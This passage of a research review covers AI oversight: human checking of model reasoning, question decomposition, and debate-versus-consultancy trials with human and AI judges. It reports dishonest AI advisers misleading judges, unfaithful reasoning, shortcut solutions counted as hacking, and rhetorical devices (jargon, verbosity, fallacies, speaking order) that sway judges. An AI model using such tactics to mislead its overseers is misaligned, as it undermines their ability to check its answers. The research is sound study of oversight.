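Some of the shortcuts also prove their answers. One problem asked for six consecutive primes whose product was a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, which is about 200,162, and tested primes near it until six of them multiplied to the right number. Ren and colleagues count this as hacking because the model did no number theory. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the multiplication proves the answer is correct. The solution is weak evidence of mathematical ability, but a supervisor who only needs the answer has no reason to reject it.

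Judging a whole solution can also mislead. In one case, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. An automated judge accepted the claim, but a human expert did the arithmetic and found that the number was 23² × 1,867. Ren and colleagues found that their automated judge tended to assess whether the text looked like a derivation, while experts checked whether the model had done the important steps. The final panel of three models agreed with experts on 75.4% of solutions and missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found.

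### Valid sub-questions and a wrong result

In *Rethinking Decomposition*, Liao, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested whether splitting a question helps language models write database queries. They wrote 100 questions about a US government database of bridges. A model either wrote a query directly or split the question into sub-questions, wrote a query for each and combined them.

In one run, 82 of the questions were split into 258 sub-questions. People rated 250 of these as valid, meaning relevant and logically correct steps toward the answer. In 76 of the 82 cases, every sub-question was valid. Yet splitting did not improve the results. In the main comparison, where both methods used GPT-4.1 mini, direct queries were right on 86 questions and the longer process on 85. Splitting fixed five failures and introduced six new ones, and it took 20.3 seconds per question instead of 6.1.

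Valid steps can produce a wrong answer when they are done in the wrong order. In one failure, the question asked for the 15 states with the most bridges, along with each state's rank among all the states by average bridge age and by total deck area. The system reduced the list to 15 states first and then ranked only those, so a state whose bridges were the 30th oldest in the country might have been ranked 8th. Both steps were necessary and only their order was wrong, so a rater could approve each sub-question without checking the order.

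The pilot is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement. People rated a different run from the one in the accuracy comparison, which split only 72 questions. Both methods failed on nine questions, so splitting can account for at most six of the 15 failures. Some mismatches were harmless, such as an extra column in the results. People rated the sub-questions but not the queries written to answer them, so some errors may have arisen before the system combined anything.

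### When a model answers each part separately

Splitting a question can still make a model's reasoning more informative. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) studied whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it actually determines the model's answer. They gave a model from the Claude 1.3 generation 1,200 multiple-choice questions and had it reason in three ways: step by step as usual, by writing and answering sub-questions in one continuous text, or by answering each sub-question in a fresh context without seeing the original question.

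| | Ordinary reasoning | Sub-questions in one text | Sub-questions in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when researchers put mistakes in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when the prompt contained a biasing hint | −11.3 points | −16.0 points | −3.6 points |

When the model ignored mistakes in its own reasoning, the reasoning probably wasn't what produced the answer. Both kinds of sub-question made the model less likely to ignore mistakes, but only separate contexts protected it from misleading hints, such as a user suggesting the wrong answer. A model that can't see the hint can't adjust its sub-answers to fit it. But this isolation lowered accuracy by about four percentage points.

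Sub-questions can also help people decide whether to trust an answer. Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022), in *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, asked 50 people to predict whether a small language model had answered a question correctly. The model was right on half the questions. For one question, it had to name the mother of the Texas businessman who co-founded a certain company. The sub-questions would be who the businessman was and who his mother was.

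People who saw only the question and the model's answer were right 58.2% of the time. Adding the sub-questions and the model's answers to them raised this to 63.5%. Adding the sub-questions without answers did not help. Sub-questions written by three automatic systems did worse than the carefully selected set, at 58.3%, 57.7% and 53.1%, which is about the same as or worse than showing no sub-questions.

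The gain was small. The model had answered the main question directly, and the researchers asked it the sub-questions separately to test its knowledge, so they were not steps in its reasoning. It got 85.1% of the sub-questions right when its main answer was right and 64.4% when its main answer was wrong, which gave people a useful but unreliable clue to whether the main answer was correct.

### How often people find the faulty step

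Process supervision with human labelers only works if the labelers notice errors. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 university students checked four- to seven-step solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. They had no time limit and spent about a minute on each solution. Students who read ordinary text identified the faulty step 66.1% of the time, compared with 85.2% for those who saw the same reasoning as an interactive diagram with arrows connecting the quantities.

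The students also said whether each solution was correct, and were right 73.5% of the time with text and 85.6% with the diagram. Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored higher, at 90%. Finding the faulty step is the better measure, and university students using plain text failed to find it a third of the time on problems meant for children. The diagram also had color-coded quantities, a summary of the problem and buttons for moving through the steps, so the study can't show which feature helped.

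*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) varied both how GPT-5 reasoned and how its reasoning looked. The researchers had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats, inserted errors into some of the solutions and showed them to 50 people. The table compares ordinary step-by-step reasoning with two formats that are more structured.

| Format | People who preferred it | False alarms on correct reasoning | Errors located |
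|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then a solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |

More people chose subproblems than any other format as the best for locating errors and for critical evaluation, yet subproblems produced the most false alarms. Lim and colleagues conclude that structure people like may not help them check. The numbers are too small to conclude much more, since the false-alarm rates for ordinary steps and subproblems would fit counts of 2 out of 26 and 5 out of 24. Each person also checked one problem in all six formats, which let them compare versions in a way a real supervisor usually can't.

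A supervisor may also want to know which steps an answer depends on. In every format, Lim's participants agreed only weakly about which step led most directly to the answer. In *GPO* (2025), 50 students looked at five solutions and chose the most critical step in each from four options. Between 44% and 88% picked the step that an automatic method had identified, compared with 25% expected by chance. But the other options were steps chosen at random, so the method's choice may have stood out.

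People did much worse when Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, asked them how a model had used its own text. The researchers removed one earlier sentence at a time from a model's reasoning and had the model rewrite the next sentence. Eighty people with university degrees then tried to identify which of four earlier sentences had affected the next one. They were right 29% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

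This is difficult partly because the sentences that affect a model may have little content. In a sample question, the model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters," and the sentence that affected this was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," rather than the one that gave the length of the sprints. A reader looking for logical support would not choose it. Levy and colleagues therefore give good reason to doubt that people can tell from the text how a model reached its answer. Their result matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the argument is valid, since that doesn't depend on how the model came to write it.

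### How mathematicians read proofs

Mathematicians check long chains of reasoning professionally, so their habits show what skilled step checking involves. Keith Weber (2008), in *How Mathematicians Determine if an Argument Is a Valid Proof*, watched eight of them decide whether proofs were valid. Besides testing lines against formal rules, they reasoned informally and tried examples. They also read a proof differently depending on whether they thought a student or a mathematician had written it.

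Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, tracked the eye movements of mathematicians and first-year students. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, which suggests they were working out the unstated reason one line follows from another. The students spent more of their time on surface features such as formulas. The mathematicians also disagreed with one another about whether some short proofs were valid.

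Researchers disagree about whether mathematicians skim a proof for its main idea before checking the details. Many mathematicians say they do. Inglis and Alcock found little sign of this, since the first reading took about half of the total reading time on average. Weber and Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos reanalyzed the same data in 2013 and concluded that mathematicians did often skim first. But even someone who reads strictly line by line checks how each line follows from the ones before it, which a judge who sees only one line can't do.

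## Trials in which judges read a whole debate

A judge who reads a whole debate can compare each claim with everything said before it, as mathematicians do when they read a proof. Trials of such debates test how well people judge a whole argument between opponents, so they don't show whether methods that rely on isolated checks work. In the first trials, debate did not help people answer questions about a story they could read for themselves. Later trials found that people were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser, largely because the adviser misled them more often.

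### Debating a story the judge can read

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) used QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long passages. In one science fiction story, a machine carries a group of people through space, and the question is whether it mainly wants to deliver them unharmed to its master or to bounty hunters. One argument for the bounty hunters was that the machine speaks of its "masters" in the plural and wants its passengers undamaged, as a bounty hunter would. A professional writer countered that the story never mentions bounty hunters. Another writer made a similar attack on the argument for the master, which was the right answer.

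The judges were 16 freelancers, the more accurate half of an initial group of 32. They had up to five minutes for each judgment, during which they could look at the story. When they also had quotations from both sides but no arguments, they chose the right answer 74.8% of the time and the wrong one 17.5% of the time, and otherwise abstained. When they had the arguments and counterarguments as well, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. When the incentives favored abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, they were wrong 13.3% of the time with arguments and 13.7% without them. None of these differences was significant.

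An earlier trial by the same group, with one argument for each side and no replies, also found that the arguments did not help judges, although the quotations did. Poor writing does not obviously explain this result, since the writers of the counterarguments earned a bonus for each judge they persuaded, and raters gave a sample of the arguments an average of more than 7 out of 10.

### Hiding the story from the judge

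Michael and colleagues took questions from the same collection but did not let the judge read the story. Their 19 participants, who served as both debaters and judges, included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Judges could ask questions in every round and end the session when they liked, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

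Dishonest advisers fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the adviser to reveal an important piece of evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote such evidence, but in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had not made good use of the evidence.

Michael and colleagues asked judges to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct, whereas the original proposal told judges to punish every lie as harshly as possible. Most judges still turned strongly against a debater they caught in an obvious lie. The original rule would sometimes have produced the wrong verdict, because debaters defending the correct answer occasionally misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose, believing it would help. Judges who weigh the whole debate can forgive such lapses, though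 they may also forgive real deception.

When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, debate had no advantage. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and it argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when an AI adviser defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

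A few months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) found that debate between AIs clearly helped judges. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument, then used the one a model rated most persuasive. They recruited 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed most with the others and gave the best explanations, without checking whether their answers were correct. These judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% with no help. Judges who could question the debaters between rounds were no more accurate than those who read a finished transcript.

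| | Parrish and colleagues | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who argued | Professional writers | People, mostly experienced debaters | GPT-4 Turbo |
| Could the judge read the story? | Yes, for up to five minutes | No | No |
| Length of debate | An argument and a counterargument for each side | 2.7 rounds on average | Three rounds, up to 900 words in total |
| Accuracy with debate | 72% | 84% | 88% |
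| Accuracy without debate | 75% with quotations only | 74% with consultancy | 78% with consultancy, 60% with no help |

### Why debate helped in the later trials

Judges who can read the story already have most of what the debaters could tell them. In the trial by Parrish and colleagues, judges who saw no arguments were right on 81% of the questions they chose to answer, so there was less room for improvement than in Khan's trial. When the story is hidden, a debate partly serves to give the judge information from someone who has read it.

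That is useful, but Irving and colleagues had a broader hope, that debate could help people supervise systems that reason better than they do. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters' only advantage over the judges was access to the text. Carro and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues in which AI judges did not consistently benefit from debate when nothing was hidden from them.

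The trials also used different baselines. Parrish compared judges who saw arguments with judges who did not, while the later trials compared debate with consultancy, in which advisers tried to mislead the judge half the time. This made consultancy easy to beat. If Michael's judges were right 60% of the time with dishonest advisers and 74% overall, they must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones. If advisers had defended the right answer nine times out of ten, accuracy would then have been about 85%, slightly better than with debate. Supervisors usually don't know how often an AI system is honest, so the worst case is still worth testing. But the ten-point advantage does not measure the benefit of debate over an ordinary AI assistant. *Confirmation bias* tests that comparison more directly.

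In the trials reported in *Confirmation bias* (2025), some people had only an adviser, and others had an adviser plus extra help, such as arguments for both answers.

Quotations probably mattered too. In both later trials, software marked the quotations that matched the story word for word. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a dishonest debater could invent a different story. In their tests, AI judges did worst when the experts could only argue and best when the experts could only quote. This fits the finding from Parrish's group that quotations helped people but arguments did not.

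But even accurate quotations can mislead a judge if they are selective. Michael's advisers quoted more new text per round than the two debaters did together (402 characters versus 362), yet judges did worse with advisers than with debaters. In a debate, an opponent can answer a misleading quotation with a better one.

Length can't explain why debate did better than consultancy. Michael's debates were about a third shorter than the consultancies, and Khan set the same word limit for both. Parrish's debates may have failed partly because they ended before anyone replied to the counterarguments. Michael's judges had stopped after one round in a quarter of the debates they got wrong. But Khan's AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. None of the three trials varied the hidden text, the quotations and the length separately with human judges, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

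### When judges already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong views, unlike an obscure science fiction story. They surveyed 650 Americans and selected 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The judges assessed specific claims, such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical ones, which someone who believes in masks could easily get wrong. They answered, went through three rounds with one or two GPT-4o advisers, and answered again. The table shows how often they were right.

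| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate raised the accuracy of both mainstream judges and skeptics by about seven points. Rahman and colleagues report that debate helped mainstream judges most, because their final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, compared with 4.7 points for skeptics. These advantages differ because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy and raised that of skeptics. The 4.7-point difference for skeptics was not significant (p = 0.2), and neither was a test of whether the effect of the format depended on people's prior beliefs (p = 0.13).

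A dishonest adviser misled mainstream judges more easily than skeptics. Among judges who started with the right answer and heard the adviser argue against it, 39.5% of mainstream judges still had it at the end, compared with 60.9% of skeptics. People who distrust official advice may also distrust an AI adviser, but the trial did not test this explanation.

The debaters could cite both reliable sources and misinformation, and judges could not open the sources to check them. Debate therefore helped here without the verified quotations that Khan considered so important. However, the researchers did not assign judges to the two formats at random. All 68 judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This made the debate judges more practiced and probably more careful.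 Their initial answers were only slightly more accurate, but those answers reflect what they knew about COVID-19 rather than how well they weighed arguments.

In an early version of the study, only AI judges assessed claims about climate change. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Rahman and colleagues report that people were 4–10% more accurate with debate than with consultancy across COVID-19 and climate claims.

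### Debates about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues ran the largest of these trials by number of participants: 507 people each judged one debate or consultancy. They hid no text from the judges. The debaters, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, knew more than most people about the ten topics, which included nuclear fusion and images of black holes. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

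Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, for example whether anyone had built aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They then chose between two statements about a narrower question. In this example, one statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the other was that it funded research into such flights but concluded that they weren't viable. After reading a debate about the statements, participants chose again.

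| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 92 | 80 |
| Right before | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right after | 57.6% | 48.8% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20.7% | 20.0% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4.3% | 22.5% |

The improvement with debate was significant (p = 0.028), while the small decline with consultancy was not. This alone does not show that debate is better than consultancy, because the debate group started ten points lower and had more errors to correct, and the difference between the two groups' final accuracy could be due to chance.

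The last two rows are more informative. Both formats corrected about a fifth of the judges, but consultancy misled far more. Of the judges who started with the right answer, 18 of 41 abandoned it after a consultancy and only 4 of 38 after a debate, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Rahman's mainstream judges showed the same pattern, going from right to wrong in 22.9% of consultancies and 8.6% of debates. In these trials, the main benefit of having an opponent was that fewer judges gave up correct answers.

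Prior beliefs still had a strong influence. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the right general belief, and from 20.0% to 44.4%, still worse than guessing, among those with the wrong one. Neither increase was significant on its own after Carro and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. Their judges held weaker opinions than Rahman's skeptics, since few people care much about supersonic aviation policy.

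The rules may have made lying harder than it would be in practice. Each debater had to defend a general position as well as the specific statement. The dishonest side in the aviation debate therefore had to deny that reliable supersonic passenger aircraft existed, and its opponent could cite Concorde in reply. A debater free to choose would probably tell a less obvious lie. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results concern average performance and not the claims on which a judge is most vulnerable. They also wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them.

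### Confidence and related questions

A supervisor who can't trust every verdict might act only on the confident ones. Carro and colleagues tested this on people who had read a debate, including some who later discussed it in a group. Overall, 61.3% of their verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those made with at least 75% confidence. At a threshold of 85%, accuracy was 75.0%, but only 27.6% of verdicts qualified. Confident verdicts were more reliable in Khan's static debates, where judges were at least 75% confident in 65% of debates and right in 94% of those.

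Judges' confidence is a less useful guide to their accuracy after a consultancy than after a debate. The average confidence of Carro's consultancy judges rose from 57% to 73%, while their accuracy fell slightly. Debate judges' confidence rose from 58% to 68%, and their accuracy improved.

In Rahman's trial, judges were overconfident after both debates and consultancies. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Their stated confidence after debates was therefore only slightly better than always answering 50%, and after consultancies it was worse.

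In Carro's trial, people who were unsure before a debate improved by about four points more than confident people, but the difference was not significant.

Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people a different question on the same topic after the debate. For example, someone who had read about American aviation policy might be asked whether a crash in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original question before the debate and 58.4% on the new one afterward. The researchers suggest that the benefit carries over, because 58.4% is close to the 57.6% scored by people who answered the original question again. But 58.4% was not significantly better than guessing, and the uncertainty in the comparison between the two groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result is compatible with full transfer or with none.

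### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested whether several judges are better than one by sorting 216 people into 72 groups of three after the trial. Everyone in a group had read the same debate. A majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterward. Weighting votes by each person's confidence gave the right answer in 65.3% of groups after the debate. Both methods were significantly more accurate after the debate than before.

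Most of this gain came from the debate rather than the voting. Individuals in these groups improved by 13 points on average, and the groups improved by 19. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, individuals were right about 59% of the time after the debate. A majority of three independent votes at that accuracy would be right about 63% of the time. Weighting the votes by confidence then raised the number of correct groups by two out of 72, which is too few to show that weighting helps.

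Voting also did little to correct shared misconceptions. After the debate, the weighted vote was right 44.4% of the time in groups where most members had started with the wrong general belief, compared with 86.1% in groups where most had started with the right one.

Discussing a debate did not reliably improve judges' accuracy. After reading a debate, 127 people talked it over in online groups for three to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, though this was not significant after correction. After the discussion, it was 62.2%, but their average confidence had risen from 66% to 71%. Another 105 people discussed the debate with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. A company that asked its judges to confer might therefore make them more confident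 without making them more accurate.

### Do AI judges benefit as much as people?

AI judges would be much cheaper than people, but the evidence on how they respond to debate is mixed. In Khan's trial, where the judges could not have known the story, AI judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% with no help. People did better than AI judges in every format. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive.

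In Rahman's trial, an ordinary GPT-4o judge was right 69.8% of the time after a debate, about as often as people. Accuracy rose to 78.5% when the researchers gave the judge a description of one participant's background and beliefs and let the debaters see it.

Carro and colleagues found no consistent benefit. The table shows their results for judges that received no instructions about what to believe.

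| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

These models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could add little to what they knew and could easily confuse them. Gemma, a small model that can run on a laptop, did no better than chance. The researchers also instructed judges to hold a right or wrong belief about each topic, to make them more like the human participants. With those instructions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. This is weak evidence about how AI judges handle their own beliefs, because a model told to hold a belief may keep it only to follow instructions.

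Discussion affected AI judges more than it affected people. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of seven judges with different models and personas, discussion without a required consensus raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Both changes were significant, but it isn't clear whether the variety in models or in personas helped the mixed panels.

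The AI judges in all three trials are much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026, so the results don't show that current models would judge poorly. They are still a reason to test an AI judge before relying on it.

### Judging the same debate in pieces

None of these trials showed the same debates whole to some people and in pieces to others. The 84% and 88% figures also can't be compared with the 69% from Ought's claim trees, because the texts, the questions and the writers of the arguments all differed.

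Michael and colleagues released their debates, so other researchers could show some new judges one disputed claim from each debate, with the quotations for and against it, and show others the full transcript. If the first group did as well as the second, that would be good evidence that people can settle a debate by ruling on a small part of it. If the first group did worse, the reason might be that the debaters wrote for someone who would read everything, and that their later turns make little sense alone. A poor choice of claim could also decide the result. In a fairer test, debaters would know in advance which kind of judge they would face, because those expecting a judge who sees only one claim would have a reason to make each claim understandable on its own.

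## Trials that changed the presentation and kept the facts

In most trials of debate, the debaters choose both their evidence and how to present it, so either could explain a wrong verdict. A few recent experiments vary the presentation and keep the evidence mostly the same. Presentation changed people's verdicts in these experiments, but in the most direct one it helped true and false conclusions about equally. Whether presentation makes debate less reliable depends on which of the two it helps more.

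### Detective debates with one side rewritten

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) staged debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers of the story had found most suspicious. In one story, a diamond necklace disappears from a bedroom during a party. The culprit is a guest whose pointed heels left marks in the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets.

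Each debater spoke three times, first describing the events, then making an accusation, then rebutting the other side. Both worked from the same story and could not invent facts. The judges saw only the debate.

The researchers started with one plain debate for each story. They had a language model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal using one of four rhetorical devices, and left the other side's words alone. They made two versions for each device and each side, which gave them 64 altered debates in addition to the 4 plain ones. The 369 judges each read one debate and earned an extra 50 cents if they picked the side accusing the real culprit.

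| Device | What the rewritten side did | Shift toward that side, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept returning to a fact from its opening speech | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relied on a reasoning error, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Restated ordinary evidence in legal or technical terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity | Added a second reason and facts to support it | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
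| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a device and 49.7% when the opponent did. The overall shift of 8.6 points is half of this gap and is statistically significant (p = 0.002), but none of the devices had a significant effect on its own. Only about 75 people judged each device, too few to show whether one works better than another.

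### Was it the style that moved the judges?

Liu and colleagues tested each altered debate on six AI judges before showing it to people. They kept it only if at least one AI judge moved toward the rewritten side and none moved away, and otherwise they regenerated it. The 8.6-point effect was therefore measured on rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge, and ordinary jargon might do less. The result is still relevant, because training a debater to win would select for persuasive arguments in a similar way.

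The selection also makes it harder to tell what changed people's judgments. When a model rewrites an argument several times, some versions will be clearer or better organized than others, whatever device they use. The plain debates passed a quality check, but nobody selected them for persuading a judge. Part of the shift could therefore come from picking the best of several drafts. A fairer comparison would include plain rewrites chosen in the same way.

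Verbosity produced the largest estimated shift, but it was also the device least like a pure change of style, because the longer version contained more evidence. A judge who hears two reasons to suspect the colonel instead of one has some grounds for suspecting him more. The estimates for the other three devices are between 7 and 9 points, so verbosity doesn't account for the whole result.

Judges chose the first speaker in 70.8% of the plain debates, slightly more often than when the first speaker used a device. Taken at face value, this means the devices helped only the second speaker. That could be chance, since only 72 people judged the plain debates, but there is still no direct evidence that a device helps the first speaker. The statistical analysis also treats the judges as independent, although they all judged versions of the same four stories, so the uncertainty about how devices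 would work in a new story is probably larger than the interval indicates.

### When a push to both sides favors falsehood

The devices changed verdicts without making judges less accurate overall. The published counts imply that judges were right 51.4% of the time in plain debates and 51.5% of the time in altered ones. They were right about 60% of the time when the side accusing the culprit used a device, and about 43% when the side accusing the innocent suspect did. The gains and losses cancelled out because the researchers gave each device to both sides equally often.

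The effects would not cancel out if only dishonest debaters used the devices. An honest debater might avoid fallacies, for example, because its developers trained it to or because fallacies are misleading. Suppose a judge would be right 80% of the time in a debate without these devices. If a device has the strength that Liu and colleagues estimated, accuracy falls to 73.5% when only the dishonest side uses it. Accuracy stays at 80% if both sides use it and the effects cancel, and falls by less than a percentage point if one side picked at random uses it.

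A device could also favor falsehood if it helped a weak case more than a strong one. For example, jargon might hide a missing step, which a sound argument wouldn't have. In the trial, the true side gained about as much from using a device as it lost when the false side used one. That gives no sign of such an effect, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

Under a strict word limit, each sentence of rhetoric also replaces a sentence of evidence. If both sides have to use rhetoric to keep up, the honest side may lose more, because better evidence is its main advantage. The trial did not test this, because no debate had both sides using a rhetorical device.

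These judges were also close to guessing even in the plain debates. People with no good grounds for a decision may be easier to sway with style than people who can see that one side is right, so the judges in Khan's trial, who were right 88% of the time, might have resisted the same devices better. But supervisors will most need debate for questions they find hard, where they may be closer to guessing.

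### Few judges noticed the device

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of the judges who read an altered debate, 55% reported bias, compared with 49% of those who read a plain one. Only 30% of the judges of altered debates correctly identified the biased side, and 11% identified the device.

Judges who identified the biased side had chosen it 48% of the time, while the other judges had chosen it 63% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that recognizing bias may lead people to discount an argument. But the judges were asked which side was biased after they gave their verdict, and people may be quicker to call an argument biased when they have already rejected it. Judges who identified the biased side were about as accurate as the others, at 52% and 51%.

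Self-reported experience didn't help either. People who said they were very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who reported little familiarity. Judges who rated their confidence 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time, no better than chance.

Of the 242 judges whose written explanations the researchers analyzed, those who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Most of the difference comes from the necklace story, where the marks in the carpet were the decisive clue. Judges of that story who cited physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, and the others in 4 of 16. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence did slightly worse than those who didn't (63% against 76%), and in the other two stories hardly anyone cited any. Telling judges to look for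 physical evidence would have helped in one of the four stories, and a dishonest debater could learn to emphasize a physical detail such as the colonel's pockets.

Liu and colleagues also propose checklists that would make judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. These checklists resemble the structured interviews that help employers, but nobody has tested them on these debates.

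### Speaking first and speaking second

Speaking order seemed to matter more than any device. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, 75% versus 32%.

The design does not separate the effect of speaking order from other causes, although Liu and colleagues say it does. The true side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the researchers never swapped the order within a story. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the stories where the true side spoke first, and 51% and 29% in the others. The stories where the true side spoke first may have been easier.

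The first speaker won 63% of the time when right and 59% of the time when wrong. These figures fit an advantage for speaking first, but two stories with misleading clues would produce the same pattern, and the researchers had deliberately chosen innocent suspects who looked guilty. The AI judges, by contrast, chose the second speaker in 15 of 24 verdicts across the four plain debates. This is weak evidence that the stories didn't favor the first speaker, since AI judges may have their own order biases.

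An earlier experiment found the opposite effect. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four AI models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings of models. The questions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether speaking order made the judge less accurate.

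Carro and colleagues attribute the second speaker's advantage to the format. The second speaker reads each of the first speaker's arguments before replying, so it has one more chance to attack, and nobody can answer its last speech. In the detective debates, the second speaker also had the last word but gained less from going second. The accusations did not respond to each other, and each rebuttal answered a fixed summary of the opposing case instead of what the opponent had written.

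The 2025 result has another possible explanation. The first speaker chose a position after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own views. The models often switched sides to suit this imaginary judge, leaving the second speaker with the other position. But the real judge was told only to be objective, so first speakers may have ended up defending the less popular answer more often. The judge also chose the same answer to a given question 86% of the time on average, whichever models were debating, so the choice of position probably mattered a great deal.

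The two experiments don't contradict each other, because they differ in the judge, the questions and what the second speaker could do. An advantage for the first speaker would fit the belief-adjustment model's prediction for short, simple material judged at the end. But neither experiment isolates the effect of order well enough to say which speaker a human judge would favor in a real debate.

Developers can reduce the effect of speaking order without knowing the correct answer. Many trials of debate have both sides write at the same time, which removes the second speaker's extra chance to reply. The judge still has to read one side first, so Carro and colleagues showed their judge each simultaneous debate in both orders. With human judges, this would take two groups, one for each order. If the groups disagreed, the supervisor would know that the verdict depended on the order and should not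 rely on that verdict.

### Seeing the AI system's answer first

A supervisor checking an AI system's work usually knows which answer the system chose, while judges in a debate with assigned sides need not know which it would choose on its own. The two studies in *Confirmation bias* tested how well people judge when they have seen the system's answer and know that the system is usually but not always right.

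In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, talked to an AI model for as long as they liked, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right on three of the four. People were right 55% of the time at first and 71% of the time after talking to the model. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always accepted the model's answer.

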